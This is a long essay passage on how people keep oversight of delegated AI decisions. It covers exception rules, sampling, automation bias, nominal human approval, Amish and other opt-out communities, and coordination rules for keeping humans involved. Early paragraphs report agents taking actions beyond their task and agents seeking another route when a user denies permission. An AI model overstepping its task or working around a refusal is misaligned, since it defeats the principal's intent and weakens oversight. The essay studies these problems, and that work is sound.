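If the AI passes only 2% of the claims to people, about two officials can check them. Which decisions people keep depends on how the principal defines an exception. If the AI passes on only the cases it finds difficult, it may drop an expensive supplier without asking, because it finds that decision easy. The sisters want to make that decision themselves because of who the supplier is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest better grounds for exceptions. People should keep closer control over actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a database, and over results that are hard to check. Where success is a matter of taste, the AI needs a person to tell it what counts as good.

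Exceptions can also reach the right person and still be approved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users wrote standing rules about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. The agent carried out 148 actions that exceeded its task. Only 15 ran automatically; the agent asked about the other 133, as the rules required, and users approved them. The rules stopped less overreach than an ordinary design in which people gave approval as the work went along.

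Checking a sample of decisions afterwards delays nobody, and the agency can choose how much to spend on it. Two officials could go through 200 randomly chosen claims a day. They would learn how well the AI decides and could correct it, but they would not decide any claims themselves. This works for decisions that the agency can reverse. It doesn't help people who refuse to allow certain means, because they would find out only after the AI had used them. Sampling usually fails because it reveals problems too late. If the AI's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, and the officials noticed 70% of the errors in their sample, they would find about three a day instead of one or two. They might need a week or two to be confident that the increase was not chance, and by then the agency would have made 500 to 1,000 additional mistakes.

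Setting aims and limits takes a few days a year, however many decisions follow. It suits people like George, the chemist who would not make weapons, because they can rule out the means they refuse to use. The person who sets the aims and limits also remains, in Raz's sense, part author of what happens, though only in outline. But an AI can keep to the limits and still defeat their purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another route when a user denies them permission, which is unwelcome if she objected to the whole idea rather than the route. If the sisters told their AI to keep their father's supplier, it might order one box of hinges from him every January and buy everything else elsewhere.

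The problem grows when AIs delegate to other AIs. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain of agents, each may pass on an instruction that breaks no rule, and the result can still be far from what the principal meant. The researchers want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request looks doubtful, which brings back some of the approvals.

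The neighbour keeps only the power to replace her AI, which takes her a few hours a year. This preserves her flexible influence if she can really use that power, but she makes no other decisions and does none of the work. She is like a company board that can dismiss its chief executive but gets all its information from him. After ten years she may not know whether another system would do better, and nobody at the firm may be able to run the business while she switches. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this loss of readiness an irony of automation.

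Anthropic's measurements, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), suggest that experienced users let agents do more without approval but also interrupt them more often. These users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agents work. Nobody has established how many agents one person can watch in this way without tiring or missing too much, and the answer probably varies a great deal with the task.

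### What 104 reviewers would catch

Adding reviewers does not always reduce mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 1% of the claims wrong, or 100 a day, and officials catch 70% of the wrong decisions they check. That rate is realistic for rare errors. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Suppose also that the AI's confidence is often low when it is wrong, so that the 200 claims it passes to people include 60 of the 100 errors.

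| Who checks | Officials needed | Wrong decisions a day, if officials never overturn a right one | Wrong decisions a day, if they overturn 1% of the right ones they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| People check 200 claims chosen at random | 2 | 99 | 101 |
| People check the 200 claims the AI is unsure about | 2 | 58 | 59 |
| People check all 10,000 claims | 104 | 30 | 129 |

If officials never overturn a correct decision, checking every claim prevents 28 more errors a day than checking only the doubtful ones. Each of those 28 takes about 29 hours to catch, compared with 24 minutes for each error caught among the doubtful claims. A family that keeps its home as a result might think the time worthwhile. But officials who check 9,900 correct decisions will wrongly overturn some. If they overturn only 1% of them, they add 99 errors, and claimants do worse than if nobody had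 checked.

The two officials who check doubtful claims do well mainly because the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If it were equally confident whether right or wrong, the 200 claims would be no better than a random sample, and the officials would stop one or two errors a day. Before relying on the AI's confidence, the agency would have to test it by checking a sample of the claims the AI was sure about.

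None of this shows that citizens are wrong to want a person to decide, whatever the effect on accuracy. Their control premium would include salaries and, on the least favourable assumptions, more wrong decisions.

### When people cannot follow the reasons

An official can at least read a benefit claim. Christiano has described a harder case, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no human can follow. The person in charge can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse because she doesn't understand it. If she always refuses, she permanently gives up many things the AI could do for her, and a rival who approves such designs gets those benefits. Requiring her approval for every action helps little here, because she has no basis for deciding.

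Her third option is to test the design without understanding it, if she can. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, riceissa distinguished understandable proposals from evaluable ones, crediting Wei Dai with the idea. In Wei Dai's later refinement, a person understands a proposal when she grasps the reasons for it herself, perhaps after an AI has answered her questions or given her lectures. A proposal is evaluable if she can run or take part in a procedure that scores it, even if she never learns why the score is high. Riceissa added that some proposals may not even be evaluable.

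For the accelerator, she could ask a competing AI to look for flaws, have both AIs predict how a short section would behave, then build that section and compare the results with the predictions. She might then have excellent reasons to trust the design without knowing why it works. People accept this more often than they realise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

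But a procedure measures only what somebody thought to measure, and testing a short section for a month may not reveal a fault that appears in the tenth year. The AIs that help check may also share a blind spot. In Christiano's own proposal for training advanced systems, several copies of the current AI assist the human overseer, and he expects the human's role to become minimal by the end.

Evaluation is enough for a government that wants a working accelerator, because it can still decide whether to build one, at what price and at what risk to the neighbours. A physicist who wants to understand the design can't get that from evaluation, and would need years of lectures. The sisters are in a similar position if their AI recommends a recruit for reasons they can't follow. A three-month trial would show them whether the recruit is a good joiner, but they would not have chosen her themselves.

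### Approval in name only

Many governments require people to oversee their algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend this. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require human review to be "meaningful". Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that most people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies call for. The policies can then do harm, because an official's approval makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the software company blame the official. Green proposes that agencies publish evidence that people can oversee an algorithm, and obtain public approval, before using it.

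*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar transfer of blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a system she barely controls by absorbing the blame when it goes wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. No indicator in the control room directly showed the level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to leaving out the control room's designers and the managers who had ignored a faulty filter.

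Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Anyone who only wants to appear to have people in charge can therefore do so cheaply by paying someone to sit at the controls.

Most overseers do try, but the AI's answer influences them. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated answer over evidence against it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when a chatbot's advice contained deliberate mistakes, even though they had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 doctors diagnosed six cases each and were free to ignore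 the chatbot. About 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who might see bad advice put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. The researchers planted errors in half the cases, far more than an agency would tolerate, so the trial shows how bad advice affects doctors but not how often they get it.

Experts who have already formed an opinion seem harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make such switches more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.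 The numbers were too small for the usual statistical tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra work, and when they thought well of AI.

The bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers, who had little stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The Pakistani doctors are a partial exception, since they showed the bias while diagnosing illnesses, though on paper. Experience in the job probably helps, but a principal should not assume it is enough.

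Telling people where to look for errors improved results in a later trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of its advice, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. They did better partly because they had guidance from three more AIs, and if all three made the same mistake as the chatbot, the light would wrongly be green.

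Someone who wants to make her own decisions may prefer to write down her answer before she sees the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. However, when Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such methods in 2021, people least liked the methods that reduced over-reliance the most. Explanations from the AI are less dependable. They help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone, but otherwise they can make people trust the AI more. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions an experiment in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

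Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. They also warn that careless approval can spread. Developers often train models on people's responses, so approving a mistake may teach the next version of a model to repeat it.

### Signs that involvement has become a formality

The agency can start with the override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that officials change. The AI gets 60 of the 200 doubtful claims wrong, so officials who catch 70% of these errors should overturn a little over 40 decisions a day. If they overturn two, either the AI has improved or they have stopped reading, and the agency can't tell which from the rate alone. A high rate could mean that officials are overturning correct decisions, so the agency should also follow up some of the overturned claims to check that the officials were usually right.

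Time per decision is easier to interpret. An official who needs five minutes to read a file but approves it in 40 seconds has not read it, as with the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a target. Difficult cases should take longer, so someone who spends 40 seconds on every claim is probably not reading them. Before blaming her, the agency should check its quota, because 60 claims an hour leaves no time to read them.

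Planted errors are the most direct test. The agency inserts claims it knows are wrong, counts how many the officials catch, and removes the rest before they affect anybody. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. They have reason to test their screeners, since undercover testers in 2015 got fake weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. If officials catch 70% of 50 planted errors in a month, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. That is precise enough to reveal that officials have stopped paying attention, but not to detect a small decline. The planted errors should resemble those the AI makes, because officials can otherwise learn to spot the fakes.

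If the results are poor, giving officials fewer claims and more time will help more than urging them to concentrate. If they still catch hardly any errors, the AI is making the decisions, and the agency should say so instead of leaving an official's name on the letter.

Planted errors show whether people are useful as checkers, but the sisters want to know whether they are still deciding whom to hire. They could ask the AI to sometimes put its shortlist in random order, and to tell them it did so only after they have hired. They hire so few people that one or two rounds won't prove much. But if over several years they have nearly always taken the first name on the list, whether or not it was shuffled, they have not been choosing their staff.

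## Opting out under protection: what the Amish and other separate communities show

The sisters could keep AI out of their hiring, and then nobody would have to test whether they were still choosing. But they would fall further behind and might need protection to stay in business. Some communities have refused far more than this for generations. Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes Daniel, an Amish furniture maker who used neither the internet nor email. Most of his customers were not Amish, and he risked losing them when they moved their ordering online. He found a service that forwards emails to the fax machine in his office. It is much slower than what his competitors use, but he has kept the business without changing how he lives.

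### How an Amish congregation decides

The Amish are a Christian group with Swiss and Alsatian roots who still travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Their numbers double about every 20 years, because families have five or more children on average and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. In the past year the Amish founded 43 new settlements and gave up none.

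The Amish accept some technologies and reject others. According to Elizabethtown College's *Technology*, they readily buy gas grills and shop tools. They refuse cars, which they think would pull the community apart, and most groups refuse mains electricity because batteries leave them more independent of the outside world.

Each congregation, or church district, makes these choices. A district has 20 to 40 households and agreed rules, called the Ordnung, that are rarely written down. Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains that members review the rules twice a year, before communion, and that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop controls the agenda, so he can hurry or delay a change, but he can't decide alone. Anyone who wants a change must argue for it. Between reviews, people try things out, and others may later ask them to stop. The Amish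 also watch what a new technology does to everyone else before they decide about it, according to the researcher Jameson Wetmore, quoted in UnHerd.

Nolt says the Amish worry most that a technology can make people independent of one another, so they often let someone use a thing without owning it. A man may hire a driver but not buy a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. Rules are strictest in schools, looser at home and loosest on distant building sites. This is an unusual kind of partial delegation, because the Amish draw the line by place and ownership rather than by type of decision, as the sisters do.

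The telephone shows how the process works over time. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones in the early 1900s, but they collectively disconnected them in 1910 after quarrels over gossip. Families then shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Building contractors started using mobile phones in the 1990s, and the churches grew alarmed when those phones gained cameras and internet access. In one settlement, which sent out about 100 building crews a day, Ems saw a replacement called the black-box phone, an ordinary handset wired to a mobile network adapter and powered from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts, it is awkward to carry, and everybody in the van can hear the call.

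Members sometimes break the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade it. Inventing compromises can also make a person unpopular. *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Allen Hoover has found this in 21 years of selling text-only computers to Amish and Mennonite businesses. But when people break a rule they voted on, their neighbours will talk to them about it, and a district of 30 households can manage a good deal this way.

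### Amish users of AI

In *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), which QOSHE reposted from New York Magazine, Erik German visits the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, belongs to a congregation that bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes and filtered internet access. He used a chatbot to write his wife a Valentine's note. She was touched but noticed at once that it didn't sound like him, and the family still teases him about it. His relative Lewis called ChatGPT on his flip phone to research an excavating machine for his employer because he had no computer nearby.

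Amish use of AI is more limited than the headline suggests. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* reports local historian Marcus Yoder's estimate that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online, and that fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. That is fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. They are mostly business owners who use AI mainly at work, and their settlement is one of the more liberal ones. Amish America treats AI as a question the churches have yet to settle.

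Lewis's call shows why it will be hard. His church sensibly banned smartphones to keep the internet out of people's pockets, but then AI became available through a telephone that the church allows. AI use is also harder for a congregation to see than car ownership, because it can't easily tell whether a member's business letter, or the voice on the other end of his phone, came from a machine.

Competition is already putting pressure on Amish rules about technology. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, says in Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." Daniel the furniture maker manages with a fax machine, so this is not true of every trade. Ems's *Amish Workarounds* reports that business owners in northern Indiana struggled to reconcile economic stability with the values of family and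 church.

### The exemptions and their limits

In 1961 American tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused to pay Social Security tax. The Amish object to the scheme because they believe the church should look after its own members. Newspapers took Byler's side, and in 1965 Congress created an exemption. According to the Social Security Administration's *Are members of religious groups exempt from paying Social Security taxes?*, members must give up all benefits, including hospital insurance, and must never have been entitled to any. Their sect must also have provided food, shelter and medical care for its dependent members continuously since the end of 1950, so a new community cannot qualify, however sincere it is. Usually only Amish and Mennonite members qualify, according to the Social Security Administration's *Services of Individuals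 Exempt From Social Security Taxes* (2004).

The best-known protection came from the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and three fathers who withdrew theirs after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, were each fined $5. The Court ruled for the fathers. The judges accepted that the Amish religion and way of life were inseparable, and that high school threatened both. They also reasoned that the exemption would do little harm, because the Amish were law-abiding and supported themselves, their children learned farming and housekeeping by doing them, and the dispute concerned only one or two years of schooling.

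The sisters would not benefit from this judgment. It gives no such protection to a way of life based on purely secular reasons, however admirable, and uses Thoreau's retreat to Walden Pond as an example. Someone who insists on interviewing her own recruits because she thinks it is part of running a firm properly also has a secular reason, so she would not be protected either.

Even a religious refusal has less protection in business. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, employed other Amish men and would not pay Social Security tax for them. The 1965 exemption covered only the self-employed, and in *United States v. Lee* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend it. The Court held that when members of a sect choose to enter commercial activity, they can't impose their own limits on the laws that bind everyone else in it. The Amish could not get a wider exemption as a right, but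 they persuaded Congress to extend it in 1988 to cases like Lee's, in which employer and employee both belong to such a sect.

This limit matters because fewer Amish can now live by farming and more depend on trade. A family with five or more children can't divide one farm among them. Peaceful Societies (2017) describes young people in southeastern Pennsylvania who move to emptier regions or open businesses in town, and Elizabethtown College lists affordable farmland among the reasons for founding new settlements. In Lancaster County an acre often costs more than $20,000, several times the national average. Owning land protects the present generation well enough, but each new generation has to buy more at prices set by outsiders.

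### An island, a voting bloc and a shogunate

The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, have refused nearly all contact. Estimates of their number run from about 50 to 200. In 1880 a British officer took six of them to Port Blair, where the two adults soon died. India has forbidden outsiders to approach the island since the 1950s, mainly to prevent epidemics, because the islanders probably have little resistance to common diseases. In the 1990s it also ended its own gift-giving expeditions. When islanders killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018, India did not prosecute them. In 2025 Indian police arrested another American who had landed on the island.

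Such protection lasts as long as the protecting government wants nothing from the land. The Indian government plans a large port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, another island in the same territory, where the Shompen live. They are a few hundred hunter-gatherers who mostly avoid outsiders. In 2024, 39 genocide scholars warned that the project would destroy them, while the government maintained that they would come to no harm. In October 2025, the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries and said that half could disappear within a decade. Survival International may overstate the danger because it campaigns for these peoples, but loggers and miners have overrun many such territories before.

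Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, the Haredim, protect themselves much more actively, through their votes. In 1948 the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, let about 400 religious students postpone military service. By 2024 the arrangement covered more than 60,000 men, and Haredim made up about 14% of the population. Their two parties won 18 of the 120 seats in parliament in 2022, and governments have often needed them for a majority. Israel's Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in June 2024 that the government had no legal basis for continuing the exemption. In July 2025 both parties left the government because it had not passed a law restoring the exemption.

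Ultra-Orthodox Israeli men who stay out of the army have to study full time, which keeps many of them out of paid work for years. Other Israelis serve longer in the reserves as a result, and the war in Gaza made this much harder to overlook. The exemption had almost no effect on the country when it covered 400 students. Amish exemptions still have a roughly similar effect, but that may change because the Amish population doubles every 20 years.

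Some Haredim in the United States are also trying to keep out AI. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* describes a meeting of rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, who objected that studying the Torah requires toil, so a machine can't do it on anyone's behalf. This is a very clear example of a process-dependent value. But the rabbis could bind only their own followers, and other groups mocked them. One woman on a forum for Orthodox mothers asked whether she was a horrible person for using a tool that helped her cope. An Amish district can enforce its rules more easily because the people who must obey them have voted on them.

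Tokugawa Japan is supposed to have given up guns as a whole country. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin describes how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, concentrated gunmaking under licence and then ordered fewer and fewer guns, so that the country returned to the sword. Perrin offered this as proof that a society can choose to go back to an older technology.

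Historians have since made the story less striking. David Howell has shown that villagers kept large numbers of guns to drive boar and deer from their crops, and the lords kept theirs in storerooms. Japan was at peace for more than two centuries, so its armies had little reason to improve their weapons. The shoguns were able to restrict guns because they had beaten every rival at home and the nearest strong enemies were an ocean away. In 1808 a British warship sailed into Nagasaki harbour and demanded supplies, and the local magistrate killed himself because he could not stop it. In 1853 an American squadron arrived and demanded trade. Japan signed treaties on poor terms, its lords rushed to buy modern rifles, and the shogunate fell in 1868. The country caught up quickly enough to defeat Russia in 1905, but by then it had abolished the samurai and the social order that the restrictions had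 protected.

### Growing without gaining influence

| Community | Who protects it | Why | What it gives up | Its say over the society around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | American courts and legislatures | Religious freedom, at little cost to others | Later schooling, Social Security benefits, many tools | Very little; few vote |
| Sentinelese | The Indian government | To prevent epidemics and avoid violence | Medicine, trade, knowledge of outside threats | None |
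| Haredim in Israel | Their own parties | Governments need their votes | Paid work and secular schooling, for many men | Considerable, and resented |
| Tokugawa Japan | Its own rulers, helped by distance | To prevent revolt and foreign interference | New weapons and most foreign trade | Full control at home, none abroad |

The Amish have lost almost completely if the measure is flexible influence. They are about one person in 900 in the United States and Canada. They don't decide what American schools teach, where the motorways go or how AI is regulated, and many of them would say these things aren't their business. But they are doing better at surviving than most of their neighbours, whose birth rates are falling.

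The growth formula for the sisters' firm also applies to population. The Amish grow about 3.1% a year and the people around them about 0.5%. If both rates continued, the Amish would equal them in number in roughly 260 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that fertile, inward-looking groups like the Amish and the Haredim may eventually replace today's mainstream culture. The rates can't be relied on to hold for that long, but the calculation does show that selection can favour people with large families over people who adopt the most productive tools, provided that others keep the peace, pay for the roads and leave those families alone.

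Unlike the other communities in the table, the Haredim shape the state around them. They do this through one contest, elections, where being slow is no disadvantage. A community that wanted to keep AI out of its own life but still have a say in the rules for everyone else would have to do something similar, and would have to expect the same resentment the Haredim face.

### Enclaves for people who refuse AI

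Several writers have suggested places where people could live without advanced AI. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a world divided into zones, some run by machines, some mixed and some for humans only. In the human-only zones, the law bans machines of human-level intelligence, and residents understand little of what happens elsewhere, but many are happy. Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a scheme that would also fit, though the essay isn't about AI. Anyone may found a community with its own rules, while a central government prevents wars between communities and guarantees everyone the right to leave.

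The novelist Paul Kingsnorth, in *Against the Machine* (2025), is closer to the Amish. He distinguishes "cooked" ascetics, who live among other people but set firm limits on which devices they use, from "raw" ones, who give up digital technology entirely. The sisters would be cooked ascetics at most.

The obvious criticism of all such plans, which Kevin Kelly makes in *What Technology Wants* (2010), is that they wouldn't work if everyone followed them. Kelly admires the Amish but points out that they don't mine the metal in their tools or make their own solar panels. This isn't a problem for an enclave that is content to remain one, just as a monastery doesn't need everybody to be a monk. But the residents would have to decide whether they could buy things made by AI. They would become very poor without these goods, but buying them would make them dependent on the system they had left, as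 Daniel depends on customers who order online.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that the people who would gain most from AI might refuse it, fall further behind, and form an underclass. Children have the most to lose, because they did not choose to opt out. In his partial dissent in *Yoder*, Justice William O. Douglas argued that the court should have asked the children whether they wanted to go to high school. An Amish teenager with eight years of schooling can leave, and perhaps one in seven does. But leaving is harder for her than it would be with a diploma, so the fact that 85% stay is imperfect evidence that they are content. Ems also mentions strict gender roles and the shunning of people the church expels. Alexander's right to leave would mean little in a world of capable AI unless the children learned something about that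 world.

### When the protector also delegates

All these plans need somebody to enforce the boundary. Tegmark's human zones depend on property rights, and it is not obvious why far more capable machines would respect them. Hanson argued in 2009 that workers could easily rob the retired but don't, partly because the laws that protect pensioners also protect workers from one another, and that AIs relying on a shared legal system would have the same reason for restraint. This seems plausible while people and machines live under the same laws. The argument seems weaker for people in a separate zone, because those outside could exclude them from the law without much risk to themselves.

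If AIs faithfully serve the people who direct them, what happens to separate communities depends on what those people want. As states come to need people less, many groups could lose protection. The Amish may be less exposed than most, because they refuse to fight and so were never much use as soldiers. They have lasted because tolerating them required little sacrifice and because many Americans like them. A government that let AI run its offices could go on tolerating them, as long as voters or rulers told it to.

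Both reasons could weaken, though. *Yoder* depended on how little the children lost by leaving school early. If AI tutors made ordinary schools far better, Amish children would lose more, and a court could reasonably decide that one or two more years mattered after all. Cheap land could disappear too. Suppose a farm costs a young couple 15 years' income today. If AI made the outside economy grow so fast that land prices rose 10% a year while Amish incomes rose 3%, the same farm would cost 56 years' income in twenty years' time. This could happen without anyone taking anything from the Amish, and those who already owned farms could sell them at a large profit. Pennsylvania taxes registered farmland on its value for farming rather than its market price, which helps owners to stay but does not help their children to buy.

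A protector can also do harm by changing its own procedures. Mille Lacs County in Minnesota stopped accepting paper applications for building permits in June 2022, as STL.News' *Minnesota Amish Fight County Over Building Rules* (2026) confirmed from the county's website. Lawyers for two Amish congregations say that for several months there was no alternative to applying online, and that the county then charged $50 for each paper form. They also say that some families built without permits and that one man went to jail after building and living in his own house. CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026) also covers the jailing, but STL.News could not confirm its circumstances or the $50 charge. The dispute is also about the building code itself, but the online form alone was enough to cause trouble, even if nobody meant it to harm the Amish.

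An office run by AI could easily repeat this on a larger scale, for example by requiring every applicant to have an AI agent to answer its questions. It could just as easily solve the problem, because a machine that reads handwriting would make paper forms almost free to process. The outcome depends on whether someone in charge remembers that a few people will never have an agent.

Distance no longer protects separate communities much. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes hill peoples in Southeast Asia who avoided lowland states for centuries by living where armies and tax collectors could hardly go. Scott thinks this ended after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and other technology let the states extend their control into the hills. A tourist with an inflatable boat can already reach North Sentinel Island easily, and only a government's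 decision keeps others away.

### Withdrawing late

The Amish of Lancaster County gave up home telephones after trying them, and churches that Nolt visited had persuaded members to hand back mobile phones. So a community can give up a technology it has already adopted. But the telephones of 1910 were only a few years old, everyone remembered how to do without them, and the whole community gave them up at once. The members who handed back mobile phones also got a replacement, a cordless telephone on a wireless network that carried calls but no texts or internet.

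Someone who withdrew from AI after twenty years of full delegation would have none of these advantages unless she had prepared them. The sisters might no longer know how to price a kitchen or judge a joiner. The existing exemptions wouldn't cover them either. The Social Security exemption is only for sects that can show they have cared for their members since 1950, and the judges in *Yoder* gave weight to three centuries of Amish history. The best argument for delegating first and withdrawing later is that the sisters would have more money than if they had held back all along, and could buy land and a workshop outright. But people who have lived by a profit figure for two decades may not want to leave. The skills are also hard to learn from a book at 50, which is why Amish children start learning their parents' work at 14.

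A mixed course seems safer. The sisters can own the building without debt, keep one product line that they could make without AI, and teach it to an apprentice. They could also join other small firms in asking for a legal right to deal with public offices and banks on paper or in person. Such a right has wide support and costs little while many people still prefer a human clerk. Once only a few hundred firms want it, they will have to hope for the kind of public sympathy Byler got when the IRS seized his horses.

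## Making human involvement a common rule

A right to use paper forms would help the sisters deal with public offices, but their neighbour's AI would go on hiring while they were still reading applications. They could also ask for a human-involvement mandate, a rule that requires all competitors, including their neighbour, to keep people in certain decisions. If every cabinet maker in the region had to interview recruits in person, the sisters would no longer fall behind by doing it.

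*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), uses ice hockey to explain why people might want such a rule. After a stick fractured the skull of Boston Bruins player Ted Green in 1969, Newsweek looked into why players didn't wear helmets. Some thought a helmet would make them play worse, and others were vain or feared ridicule. One said that going without was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that "nobody would mind" if the league made everyone wear a helmet. Green's teammate Don Awrey promised to start wearing one, but Schelling remarked that television viewers could see he hadn't. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots.

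The two cabinet firms could be in the same position. Suppose the neighbour would also like to choose her own staff, and delegates only because she would lose business otherwise. The firms share $100,000 of profit a year. Each earns $50,000 if they use the same methods, but if only one delegates, it earns $70,000 and the other earns $30,000. Choosing their own staff is worth $10,000 a year to the owners of each firm. The table shows profit plus this value, in thousands of dollars, with the sisters' total first.

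| | Neighbour keeps people involved | Neighbour delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Sisters keep people involved** | 60, 60 | 40, 70 |
| **Sisters delegate** | 70, 40 | 50, 50 |

The sisters gain $10,000 by delegating, whatever the neighbour does, and the same is true for her. So both firms delegate and end up with $50,000 each, although both would prefer $60,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that made both firms keep people involved would leave each $10,000 better off, and neither would lose business to the other.

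Schelling was mainly interested in larger groups, where it matters how many people have to join before restraint pays. If some whalers agree to limit their catch while others hunt freely, the restrained ones may gain nothing no matter how many join, because the others take the whales they leave. But if a few shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, they can come out ahead even though everyone else uses the light for free. Cabinet makers are more like the whalers, since rivals that delegate to AI can take the orders that restrained firms are too slow to win. Friends who agree to write their own wedding speeches are more like the shipowners, because they lose nothing when strangers use AI.

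A rule can also change what people think of those who show restraint. Schelling noted that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look like a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the helmet his league requires. Similarly, the sisters' bank might see their interviews as a sign of bad management now, but it might stop noticing them if every firm held interviews.

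The National Hockey League required helmets in 1979, but only for players who signed their first contract after that June. The last player without a helmet retired in 1997.

### Races that everyone would stop, and races that somebody is winning

The table assumes that the neighbour wants to choose her own staff. If she doesn't, she earns 50 when both firms keep people involved, 50 when both delegate and 70 when only she delegates. The rule would cost her $20,000 a year and give her nothing in return. The sisters would gain the same $20,000 from the rule, so paying her to agree would leave them no better off.

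Whether a rule can work by consent depends on a distinction Carlsmith draws in his 2025 talk. In some races, all the competitors end up worse off than they need to be. Two countries that fear each other may both build large arsenals when both would rather have small ones and spend the money on something else. Carlsmith thinks agreement can solve many such problems, though it may be difficult in practice, because nobody wants the waste. In other races, a rival wants what the race rewards. His extreme example is a civilisation like Shulman's Locusts, which want only to expand. It would turn down any offer to stop, and anyone who held back in the hope that it would do the same would lose.

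The neighbour is much less extreme, and an ordinary law can bind her without her consent. Such laws are common. Most German shops, for example, must stay closed on Sundays whether or not their owners want the day off. But such a rule takes something from one person to give it to another, so its supporters need a better argument than that everyone will eventually be grateful for it.

Carlsmith worries that preventing a kind of competition requires someone with the power to prevent it, and that this power could bring tyranny, stagnation or the vices of guilds and monopolies. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such prevention, at least against rivals who want only power. His argument about civilisations doesn't settle what a town should do about cabinet makers, where much less is at stake on either side, but it does give the sisters a reason to prefer rules that need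 little policing.

### Changing the contest

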